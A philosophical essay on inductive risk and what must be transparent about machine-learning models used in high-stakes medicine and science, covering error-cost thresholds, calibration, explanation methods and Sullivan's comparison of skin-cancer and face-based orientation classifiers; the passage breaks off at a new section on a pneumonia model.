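# Inductive risk and transparency requirements for machine learning in high-stakes science and policy

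## Costly errors, standards of evidence and what can be opaque in a model

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a conclusion on incomplete evidence. The idea grew out of a dispute in the philosophy of science in the 1940s and 1950s over whether scientists can do their work without making moral judgments. Many philosophers now think scientists cannot, at least when a wrong conclusion would hurt someone. They think that the worse the possible error, the stronger the evidence should be before anyone relies on the conclusion.

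This old dispute now arises for machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules by fitting data rather than from a programmer. Such models now help people read medical scans, forecast storms, rate defendants and pick welfare claims for investigation. Many are opaque, meaning that people cannot know or follow the workings that matter. Opacity makes it hard to judge whether an output rests on good evidence, and anyone who risks a serious error has to make that judgment. So it matters which parts of a model's reasoning people must be able to check before they act on it, and how that requirement differs from the more familiar demand that AI systems provide explanations.

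### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument from inductive risk its classic form. Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be more confident that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects before accepting either hypothesis. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously thought of the problem that way.

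Rudner argued that value judgments are part of scientific inference itself. Earlier critics of value-free science had pointed to the decision to have science at all, or to the choice of one research problem over another, and defenders could answer that those decisions come before the science starts. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent significance level accepts a false alarm in one out of every twenty tests where there is nothing to find, and no fact about the world makes 5 per cent the right threshold rather than 1 per cent. Rudner still thought objectivity was possible, and that it lies partly in being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. Today this idea appears as value transparency, the disclosure of the values that shaped a model.

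The name "inductive risk" came later, from Carl Hempel's 1965 essay *Science and Human Values*. Hempel held that a value judgment can never count as evidence for or against a hypothesis, but that values are needed to assess a rule for accepting hypotheses. Such a rule has four possible outcomes (accepting a truth, rejecting a falsehood, accepting a falsehood, rejecting a truth), and in Hempel's view nobody can say whether the rule is good without first putting a value on each. If accepting the hypothesis leads to some practical action, those values have to be non-epistemic, meaning moral, social or practical rather than concerned only with truth and evidence. If no particular action follows, Hempel thought the values would have to come from the goals of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

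Hempel and Rudner both located the risk at the end of an inquiry, when somebody accepts a hypothesis, but the philosopher Heather Douglas found it much earlier. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) uses the example of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In a 1978 study, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have read the slides from the female rats at least three times: the original team, a reviewer for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven working at the paper industry's request in 1990. The tumour counts changed with each reading, although nobody had repeated the experiment. The last panel had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but its members still had to settle disagreements by majority vote.

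A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false positives but a number of false negatives. Dioxins will then look safer than they are, and regulators who rely on the study will set looser limits, as the state of Maine did after the 1990 reading. Calling every borderline growth malignant protects the public better but may burden industry needlessly. Pathologists make this judgment before any hypothesis test. Hiding the dose groups from them would normally help, but here it could not fully work because the two higher doses also caused liver damage that pathologists can see under the microscope.

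Douglas found the same pattern in the interpretation of the results. Toxicologists disagreed over whether dioxins have a threshold dose below which they cause no cancer. The rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in tumours, which suggests a threshold. But the group had only 50 animals, too few to detect an increase of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about a hundred times more dioxin in the environment than countries that did not, such as the United States.

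On Douglas's account, values bear on how much evidence is enough, but wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it. Non-epistemic values play no role where the chance of error is negligible or where nothing outside the laboratory depends on the answer. Within those limits, the rat-liver case applies to machine learning almost unchanged. A model for recognising tumours learns from slides that pathologists have labelled. If they resolved doubtful cases towards "benign", the model will reproduce that leaning before anyone has considered the consequences of errors.

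### Whether scientists can leave the values to others

One response to Rudner is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), using the example of a batch of polio vaccine whose samples contain no active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs more confidence that the whole batch is safe than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which of them will use the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore apply the wrong standard for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard anybody might need does not help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both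 of them the same probability and leave the decision to each.

Rudner had already answered this objection three years earlier. He argued that to report that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which carries its own risk of error. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. This is consistent, but Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's point was among the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Rudner has the stronger argument wherever a number has to go into a report or a computer, because somebody has to choose 0.12 rather than 0.2. The part of Jeffrey's case that survives is his point that users with different things at stake should not have to share one verdict.

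More than half a century later, the philosopher Gregor Betz offered a more flexible version. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that critics like Rudner and Douglas assume scientists must deliver plain statements, such as "dioxins are carcinogenic" or "the safe dose is X", when scientists can also hedge. They can report ranges, run the analysis under each rival model, vary the significance level and publish all the results, or make a finding conditional on an assumption that the reader is free to reject. Betz bases his proposal on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and suggests a kind of statement for each.

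Douglas had anticipated this argument in a 2009 book. She argued that a statement of uncertainty is itself an estimate, and that anyone who treats it as accurate enough is judging the consequences of its being wrong to be tolerable. Betz answered that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, and that the remaining doubt then affects no decision.

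That may well be right, but safer claims tend to be less informative. "We cannot rule out harm" is nearly certain and often nearly useless to a regulator who has to pick a number, so deciding how far to hedge means weighing informativeness against the risk of error. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and this looks like one of them. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies to Betz that the climate panel still has to "translate" claims for its audience. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, without Rudner's assumption about the form their advice must take.

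The debate over non-epistemic values in science is not quite over, although the economist Charles Manski quotes a 2022 verdict that it "has largely come to a close". Hatchwell renews the defence of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*. *Inductive risk* (2022) argues that an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities need not make the kind of value judgments that would undermine value-free science, though in some cases the scientist should make them.

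Two hospitals can apply different standards to the same probability from a classifier, so the classifier seems to do what Jeffrey asked of the scientist. But the probability already reflects the labellers' decisions about borderline cases, and its users cannot hedge it in Betz's way unless they can find out which assumptions and inputs it depends on.

### From error costs to a threshold

Decision theory turns "how strong is strong enough" into arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a probability *p* that a patient has a disease, and a doctor can either act (order a biopsy, say) or not. An error cost is the harm that people assign to a false positive or a false negative. Write C_FP for the cost of acting on a healthy patient and C_FN for the cost of missing a sick one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Not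 acting goes wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and rearranging gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference on unequal error costs in machine learning. When false positives and false negatives have equal costs, the probability threshold for acting is 0.5. Treating a sick patient usually has costs too, but the same reasoning applies if C_FN, the cost of a false negative, is defined as the extra harm of not treating a sick patient compared with treating them.

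If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The doctor should then act whenever the probability of disease is above 0.1, even if the patient is probably healthy. With the loss from a false alarm set to 1, the expected losses are as follows.

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
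| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Do not act |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.81 | Do not act |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.08 | Act |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.40 | Act |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer someone's values from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more, but not if it were lower. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Some medical researchers follow Jeffrey's division of labour by reporting results at several thresholds and leaving the choice to their readers. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, which concerns a model for sending heart patients straight to an invasive test, gives the consequences per 1,000 patients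 at thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent. Someone who picks 5 per cent counts one missed patient as equal to 19 unnecessary referrals, while someone who picks 30 per cent counts one as equal to a little over two.

Input sensitivity is how much an output changes when an input changes, and the table shows where it matters most. If a small change in the inputs had moved the patient with a score of 0.12 to 0.09, that patient would have gone home. The same shift of 0.03 for a patient at 0.60 would not change what anyone does.

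When a score is near the threshold, choosing the wrong side does little harm only if the score is accurate. With these losses, the wrong choice loses ten times the distance between the true probability and 0.1, so wrongly sending home a patient whose risk really is 0.12 loses only 0.2. But suppose a patient's real risk is 0.30, and the score dropped to 0.09 because of something unrelated to the disease, such as the hour at which a nurse entered the data. Sending that patient home loses 2.0, ten times as much, and a doctor could catch the error only by learning what had lowered the score.

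### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of this assumes that *p* is a real probability. A model's raw score often is not, so it needs calibrating. A model is calibrated when about 12 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.12 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees any error rate when scores are overconfident or badly calibrated. Engineers can correct much of this miscalibration afterwards by comparing scores with known outcomes and adjusting them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a single decision requires calibration only at the threshold, because everywhere else it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case falls on.

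Calibration is a property of groups, however, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) describes how individual probabilities can vary around the average behind one calibrated score. If half the patients who score 0.12 have a true risk of 0.02 and the other half have a risk of 0.22, the score is perfectly calibrated. The expected cost is 0.88 per patient if the doctor acts on all of them, but it would be 0.48 if the doctor could tell the halves apart and act only on the second. A model can therefore pass every calibration test without using the feature that separates the two groups, so checking the probabilities does not replace checking what they are based on.

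If the scores are trustworthy but many fall in a doubtful region, the model can refer those cases to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) calculates when this is worthwhile. Suppose a human review carries a loss of 1, a false positive 5 and a false negative 20, and let *p* be the probability that a case is positive. An automatic "no" has a lower expected loss than a review only when 20 × *p* is below 1, so *p* must be below 0.05, and an automatic "yes" only when 5 × (1 − *p*) is below 1, so *p* must be above 0.8. Cases in between go to a reviewer. The calculation assumes that scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes, which is optimistic about reviewers given what happened with the rat livers.

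Costs can be as uncertain as probabilities and can differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, summarised work with B. Zadrozny on estimating both costs and probabilities from data. But estimation needs relevant data, which are sometimes unavailable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should then report bounds that give the full range of values compatible with the data and with assumptions they can defend.

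Bounds on a patient's risk can be enough for a decision. If the risk lies between 0.12 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.1, the doctor should act, and narrowing the range would not change the decision. If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.30, it includes the threshold and the doctor needs a further rule. One candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the action with the least bad worst case. The expected loss is at most 0.95 from acting (if the risk is 0.05) and at most 2.70 from not acting (if it is 0.30), so the rule favours acting. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism, allowed that it is sometimes sensible, and complained that nobody had said when. Choosing a rule therefore also involves values.

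### Three kinds of transparency

People who need to know what a score responds to need some access to the model, and that access can take several forms. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency, and argues that a system can have any one of them without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Machine learning complicates this because it involves two algorithms. One is the learning procedure, which the engineers wrote and usually understand well. The other is the rule that the procedure produces from the data. With a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple connected units, an engineer can understand the learning procedure thoroughly but have very little idea of the rule.

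Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Code can contain errors that produce wrong numbers without any warning. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the universe, ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. For a neural network, even complete structural knowledge can be unhelpful, because someone with enough patience could trace an image through every unit and still not understand why the network classified it as a tumour.

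Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers on balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Run transparency also covers problems in the data. When engineers at Google used a network trained to recognise objects in photographs to generate pictures of what it classified as a dumbbell, the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The training photographs had apparently shown weights being lifted by people, and the network's successes alone would not have revealed that arms had become part of its criterion.

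Inductive risk bears unequally on functional, structural and run transparency. A person worried about an error with serious consequences needs to know which features and dependencies the model relied on for a given output. Those lie in the learned rule and the data behind it, so identifying them mostly requires functional and run transparency. Governments and companies are often asked to publish their source code, but this provides structural transparency and may leave those features and dependencies as obscure as before.

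Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, compares scientists' complaints about opacity to the symptoms of a disease and finds that they have more than one cause, including a lack of informative higher-level descriptions of what models do. Beisbart leaves open the option of treating "opacity" as an umbrella term for many difficulties, in which case it makes little sense to demand transparency without specifying the difficulty.

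### Explaining one output and explaining a model

Explainable AI (XAI) methods produce human-readable accounts of how a model behaves or why it gave an output. Most don't change the model and work from outside it or after the fact. Their value depends on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and even a fluent and plausible explanation can be very unfaithful.

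Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. One well-known tool, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many small changes to one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. In a medical example, the doctor sees a line such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" next to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a partial form of functional transparency, useful because a strange entry in the list (a toe injury as a reason for predicting short sight) can expose a bad correlation. But the list only approximates the diagnostic model's behaviour near one patient, and the model itself did not build a linear formula over a handful of symptoms.

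Saliency maps colour each part of an image according to how strongly the model's output depends on it. The simplest version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A doctor looking at an X-ray can then see whether the highlighted region lies over the lung or over the corner of the film. But the map shows only location, so if a patch of lung is highlighted, it does not show whether the model responded to a tumour, a rib or a drainage tube there.

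A counterfactual explanation states which input changes would have changed the output, for example, "with a blood pressure ten points lower, the score would have been 0.09 instead of 0.12." This form suits threshold decisions because it identifies a change that would move the case across the threshold. There are usually many such changes, however, and the software must select which to report, often the smallest. The explanation also describes only the model, so it does not establish that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the patient's risk.

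All three methods normally explain one output. Explaining a whole model means describing how it treats inputs in general, as the Google pictures did for everything the network would call a dumbbell. Creel argues that neither kind of explanation can replace the other. A program might have one path that anybody can follow, such as the one that leads to an error message, while the rest is impenetrable. Similarly, even if the explanations for a thousand patients are sensible, the model may still apply a foolish rule to the next one. A good general description, in turn, may be too coarse to explain why a particular patient scored 0.12. Someone deciding about a single patient therefore needs an explanation of that patient's score, while deciding whether a hospital should use the model at all requires the general description.

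### What general demands for explanation ask for

Creel names the main groups who want transparency and why they want it. Scientists want to explain the phenomena they study and to catch artefacts, which are results that come from the instrument and not from nature. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Some physicists have called it "a nightmare" to let a system they cannot inspect choose what to discard. Engineers want to find and fix faults. Doctors often refuse to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even where it has reduced errors. Citizens want to know why a decision went against them, and European law gives them some claim to an answer.

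These demands differ in audience as much as in content. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat opacity as a property of an AI system and sometimes as a fact about the situation of the people who deal with it. In the second sense, the same model can be transparent to its builder and opaque to the patient, and a step-by-step trace that is useful to the builder would be useless to the doctor.

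The general demands all ask for an account that some person can understand, and they mostly ask for it however serious an error would be. A film recommendation and a cancer score can both come with a list of top features. The demand that follows from inductive risk is narrower and in places much harder to meet. It rises with the stakes, as the philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued for opaque models in particular. It concerns the dependencies that could push a case over the threshold for a bad reason, whether or not they make a satisfying explanation. The affected person's understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. A patient may find three listed symptoms entirely convincing, but if the score also depended on the hour of data entry and the list left that out, the list would not help the doctor catch the resulting mistake.

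## Two image classifiers and the argument that higher stakes demand more transparency

*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) compares two deep neural networks. One classifies photographs of skin lesions, and the other predicts from photographs of faces whether people are gay. The networks work in roughly the same way and are about equally opaque. But Sullivan thinks researchers need more evidence about the second, and need to know more about how it reaches its outputs, before they use it to explain anything.

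### The skin-cancer classifier

In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues published a network that sorted skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. As *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes, they began with Inception v3, a Google network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday pictures into 1,000 classes, and trained it further on skin lesions. They had 129,450 labelled images from public archives and Stanford Hospital. They resized the photographs because Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The network works from the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

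*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the network was right 72.1 per cent of the time and clinicians 65.8 per cent when the choice was between malignant, benign and not a tumour. With nine classes, the network was right 55.4 per cent of the time and clinicians 54.2 per cent, a gap smaller than the network's margin of error (random guessing would get 11 per cent). The review calls the two comparable, while Sullivan writes that the network outperformed dermatologists.

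A false negative from such a classifier could leave a melanoma to spread, and a false positive could lead to a needless biopsy. Outsiders had little chance to check for either error because Esteva and colleagues did not release their data or test the network on a public benchmark. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* concludes that this made the results impossible to reproduce or validate. The training images also showed mostly light skin, so the network is unreliable on darker skin.

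### The classifier of sexual orientation

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published their network in 2018. They used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites, where the users had stated their sexual orientation. Sullivan (2022) reports in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, the network told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women.

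These figures measure how well the network ranks pairs, which is easier than classifying individuals correctly in a population where most people are straight. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a pairwise score of 91 per cent allows a threshold that classifies roughly 83 per cent of gay men and 83 per cent of straight men correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, the network would then correctly label about 42 men as gay and mislabel about 162 straight men as gay, so about four out of five men it labelled gay would be straight.

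Wang and Kosinski wanted to know whether a computer could identify sexual orientation from facial features alone. They also wanted evidence for the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex orientation to too little exposure to male hormones before birth in males and too much in females. The theory predicts that gay people will tend to have facial features less typical of their sex. If the classifier had detected such features, its accuracy would have been some evidence for the theory.

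But the network also responded to grooming, and Sullivan's papers differ on how this was discovered. According to *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Wang and Kosinski themselves noted that many of the features were cultural, such as grooming habits and the conventions of dating-profile pictures. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the researchers used saliency maps and found a heavy emphasis on superficial features like make-up and hairstyle. The difference matters for judging explanation tools. A saliency map shows only location, so a highlighted eye region could reflect eye shape or eyeliner. To find out which, somebody would have to change the make-up, keep the face the same and run the network again.

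Make-up and profile-picture conventions have nothing to do with hormones in the womb, so to the extent that the network relied on them, its accuracy was not evidence for the theory. The design was also flawed because it treated sexual orientation as fixed and binary, and openly gay users of dating sites as representative of gay people in general.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about. She argues that opacity usually doesn't prevent such learning.

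Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which does not use machine learning. Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30 per cent of its own kind among its neighbours. After enough moves the board was segregated. Everyone can follow the rule, but at first nobody had evidence that preferences of this kind drive where real people live. The model therefore gave only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation could arise. Researchers took years to test the idea empirically and find some limited evidence for it, and learning how somebody had programmed the model would not have helped them.

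Sullivan then compares three neural networks. The skin-cancer classifier has low link uncertainty, because doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The face classifier has high link uncertainty, because the existing evidence mostly counts against the theory it was supposed to support. Deep Patient, a network that predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records, is somewhere in between. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a poor indicator of illness. This suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases themselves.

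The three networks are about equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, and Sullivan infers that link uncertainty explains the difference. Link uncertainty does seem to matter, but the comparison cannot show that opacity is harmless, because opacity doesn't vary. To measure opacity's effect, one would need to compare networks with equally good links to the world but different degrees of opacity.

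### The argument step by step

Sullivan's paper on inductive risk adds the cost of error to this account. Its argument has seven steps:

1. A model explains a phenomenon only if it captures dependencies that hold in the phenomenon, of the form "if *x* had been different, *y* would have been different".
2. Evidence never completely settles whether a dependency holds, so anyone who accepts one risks an error.
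3. The worse the consequences of wrongly accepting a dependency, the more evidence people need before they accept it.
4. So models with higher stakes need more independent evidence that their dependencies hold in the world. Sullivan calls this the external problem of opacity.
5. Nobody builds the dependencies into a neural network by hand. Researchers have to extract them after training, and they may extract them wrongly.
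6. An extracted dependency is a reason to accept the model only if the model really uses it.
7. So models with higher stakes also need stricter checks that the extracted dependencies are the model's own. This is the internal problem of opacity.

Sullivan adopts step 1 as a working hypothesis and doesn't defend it at length. Step 2 covers the data as well as the finished model. Her example is a study by Emma Pierson and colleagues of racial bias in American police stops, which used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. Pierson and colleagues thought this could introduce errors and suggested asking the drivers, or having a third party judge from licence photographs. If errors in the records hide real bias, nobody will fix it. Choosing which record to treat as the truth about someone's race is also partly a social and political decision, even when everybody agrees on the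 research question.

Step 3 applies Rudner's principle to models. For the face classifier, Sullivan points to the history of phrenology and physiognomy, the supposed sciences of reading character from the skull and the face, which people used to justify racism, sexism and eugenics. Gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Sullivan concludes that a theory of this type needs more evidence than its competitors before anyone accepts it.

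This argument is plausible, but the two classifiers are not an ideal test of it. The dependency behind the face classifier is dangerous if wrong, but it was also unlikely to be right given what scientists already knew. An unlikely claim needs more evidence even if nothing is at stake, so the contrast with the skin-cancer classifier does not isolate the effect of stakes. It would be better to compare the skin-cancer classifier with a model that reads handwritten numbers, which Sullivan mentions only in passing. Both handwriting and moles have well-understood links between appearance and category, but a mistaken belief about which moles are dangerous can kill someone.

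Step 5 marks a difference between neural networks and older kinds of scientific model. A physicist who writes an equation for heat flow knows what dependency it contains because she put it there. With a neural network, researchers need XAI methods to find the dependencies, and Sullivan warns that most, if not all, of these methods can mislead to some degree. Saliency maps can look the same for different classes, and counterfactual explanations can contradict one another. If a more reliable method needs far more computing power, researchers working on a high-stakes model should use it anyway, whereas those classifying handwritten numbers need not.

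### Whether external evidence could be enough

A need for more evidence isn't obviously a need for more transparency. If a model has very strong external support, it isn't clear why anyone should also have to know what it relies on.

A good answer, at least for explanation, is that external evidence supports a particular dependency, and the model may be using a different one. Suppose biologists proved that prenatal hormones influence both face shape and sexual orientation. If Wang and Kosinski's network was responding to eyeliner, it still would not explain anyone's orientation by hormones.

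A model explains a phenomenon through some dependency only if the dependency holds in the world and the model relies on it. The probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability of either. So if the hormone effect is 99 per cent certain, but the chance that the network relies on the shape of the face is only 60 per cent, the explanation is at most 60 per cent certain. Further research on hormones would not change that. If the stakes are high enough to require 99 per cent certainty for the explanation, each of the two claims must be at least 99 per cent certain. Raising the standard for the explanation therefore also raises the standard for the claim about what the model relies on, which is step 7.

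The conclusion is weaker than the word "transparency" may suggest, though, because people can learn what a network relies on without following its internal calculations. They could photograph the same volunteers with and without make-up, or test the network on pictures taken under identical conditions. If the accuracy collapsed, the network had probably been relying on grooming or photographic habits. If it held up, make-up could not fully explain the accuracy, although another explanation that nobody had thought to control for might remain. Such tests provide some of what Creel calls functional transparency, the kind that Sullivan mainly has in mind.

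Sullivan also says that the face classifier requires more fine-grained dependencies than the skin-cancer classifier. By itself, the argument from stakes shows only that people should be more certain of what the model relies on, not that they need to know it in more detail. Detail becomes necessary when a coarse description, such as "the network responds to the eye region", covers both a good reason and a bad one. That description would be just as ambiguous if the stakes were low.

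Sullivan limits the argument to explanation and understanding. In a footnote she allows that the need for transparency might even be smaller in some high-stakes settings when people only want to use a model. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses does not need the network to explain melanoma, so step 1 does not apply to it. Whether a good record of accuracy is then enough is a separate dispute. Under this argument, harm from a bad diagnosis is a reason for transparency only if it comes from accepting a false account of the phenomenon, as when doctors come to believe that a harmless-looking pattern is safe.

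### Correlations and explanations

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that the link-uncertainty view requires too little knowledge of the model. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart repeats their complaint that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations, which give the real reason why something happens. A network could have very low link uncertainty because strong evidence shows that it tracks correlations accurately, but that would not help with explanation if the network contained only correlations.

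Sullivan states the skin-cancer classifier's dependency roughly as "if these visual patterns had not been present, the mole would not have been a melanoma". This is well supported as a claim about correlation but false as a causal claim, since covering a dark patch with make-up would remove the pattern from the photograph without removing the cancer. The network can help a doctor explain why a mole should be biopsied, but it does not explain why the patient has cancer.

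Beisbart argues that scientists usually cannot tell whether a network contains an explanation, because they lack informative descriptions of what it does with information about the world. A complicated computer simulation can be just as hard to follow, but its builders often know that they have put the relevant laws of nature into it. But Beisbart accepts that networks can help people find explanations if researchers run them on many different inputs. For example, Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a machine-learning model (not a neural network) on climate data and ran it with and without human influences. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included those influences.

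This method requires no detailed knowledge of a model's internals, but it works only if changing the input doesn't also change some other cause that the researchers left out. They often need to know a good deal about the right explanation already to be sure of that.

Sullivan has not answered Räz and Beisbart in detail, but two other papers contain the beginnings of a reply. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) responds to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, saying that most machine-learning models provide only how-possibly explanations and that further research has to turn these into something stronger. How much people must know about a model's learned weights depends partly on the risk of error and is largely a matter of link uncertainty. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan describes two translations that connect a network to the world, one from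 the network's weights to features that people understand, and another from those features to the phenomenon. She grants that if nobody knows how to make these translations, opacity may become a problem.

That concession brings the two sides fairly close. Both now require people to know which features the network relies on, and their remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the missing knowledge "opacity" or "link uncertainty". The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, finding out that the face classifier responds to make-up both teaches people something about the network and weakens its link to the hormone theory. In the wider debate, *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that users of ordinary networks don't do the interpretive work that normally makes a model represent something, and proposes using theory to constrain the network's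 design instead.

### Why a benchmark score is not external validation

Both classifiers had impressive scores on test photographs, but in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain why such a score alone is not the external evidence that Sullivan asks for. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what conclusions test scores justify, such as whether a score on a set of puzzles measures intelligence. In machine learning, a score supports a conclusion when combined with certain assumptions, and researchers have to provide evidence for each assumption.

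The weakest conclusion is that the model will do about as well on new cases from the same source as it did on the test data. This generalisation inference requires test data that are independent of the model, sampled at random from one population and numerous enough. Stronger conclusions need further assumptions, as the table shows for the two classifiers.

| Conclusion from a good score | Further assumption | Skin-cancer classifier | Face classifier |
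|---|---|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new cases from the same source | None beyond sound sampling | New images from the same archives | New users of the same dating sites |
| It will do as well on other datasets (extrapolation) | Performance stays stable when the data change | Other clinics, darker skin | Passport photographs, people who don't use dating sites |
| It is good at the task in general (conceptualisation) | The test captures what the task is about | Recognising skin cancer | Recognising orientation from facial features |

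Even the second row can fail when the data change very little. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, the collection of everyday pictures on which Inception v3 was first trained. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new pictures using the original method, well-known models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on them. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the benchmark was still useful for choosing between them, but it underestimated how often each would be wrong, which a doctor needs to know when setting a threshold.

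Validity theorists also have a term for the face classifier's problem, construct irrelevance, which occurs when something other than the trait of interest affects the score. It is hard to detect because the irrelevant factor can raise performance as well as lower it. Make-up raised the classifier's performance, and new photographs from the same websites would have contained the same make-up, so the score would have stayed high however many Wang and Kosinski had added.

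Freiesleben and Zezulka connect this to inductive risk through the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds were doing, using survey data on more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable. If people wrongly accept that they are, they may give up on predictions that would have improved public policy. If people wrongly believe that lives are highly predictable, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the families they meant to help. Accepting a scientific claim can have these consequences even if nobody deploys any of the 160 models, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the consequences should affect how much evidence people demand.

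Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for that further evidence by interviewing 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family. The survey had no question about such support, so no model trained on it could have used this information, and no score could have revealed that it was missing.

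## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Sullivan's argument leaves open whether a good track record is enough when a hospital wants only correct predictions. A pneumonia project from the 1990s is a useful test, because the researchers refused to try its neural networks on patients even though these were its most accurate models. One of the project's simpler models had learned that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

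### Choosing whom to send home

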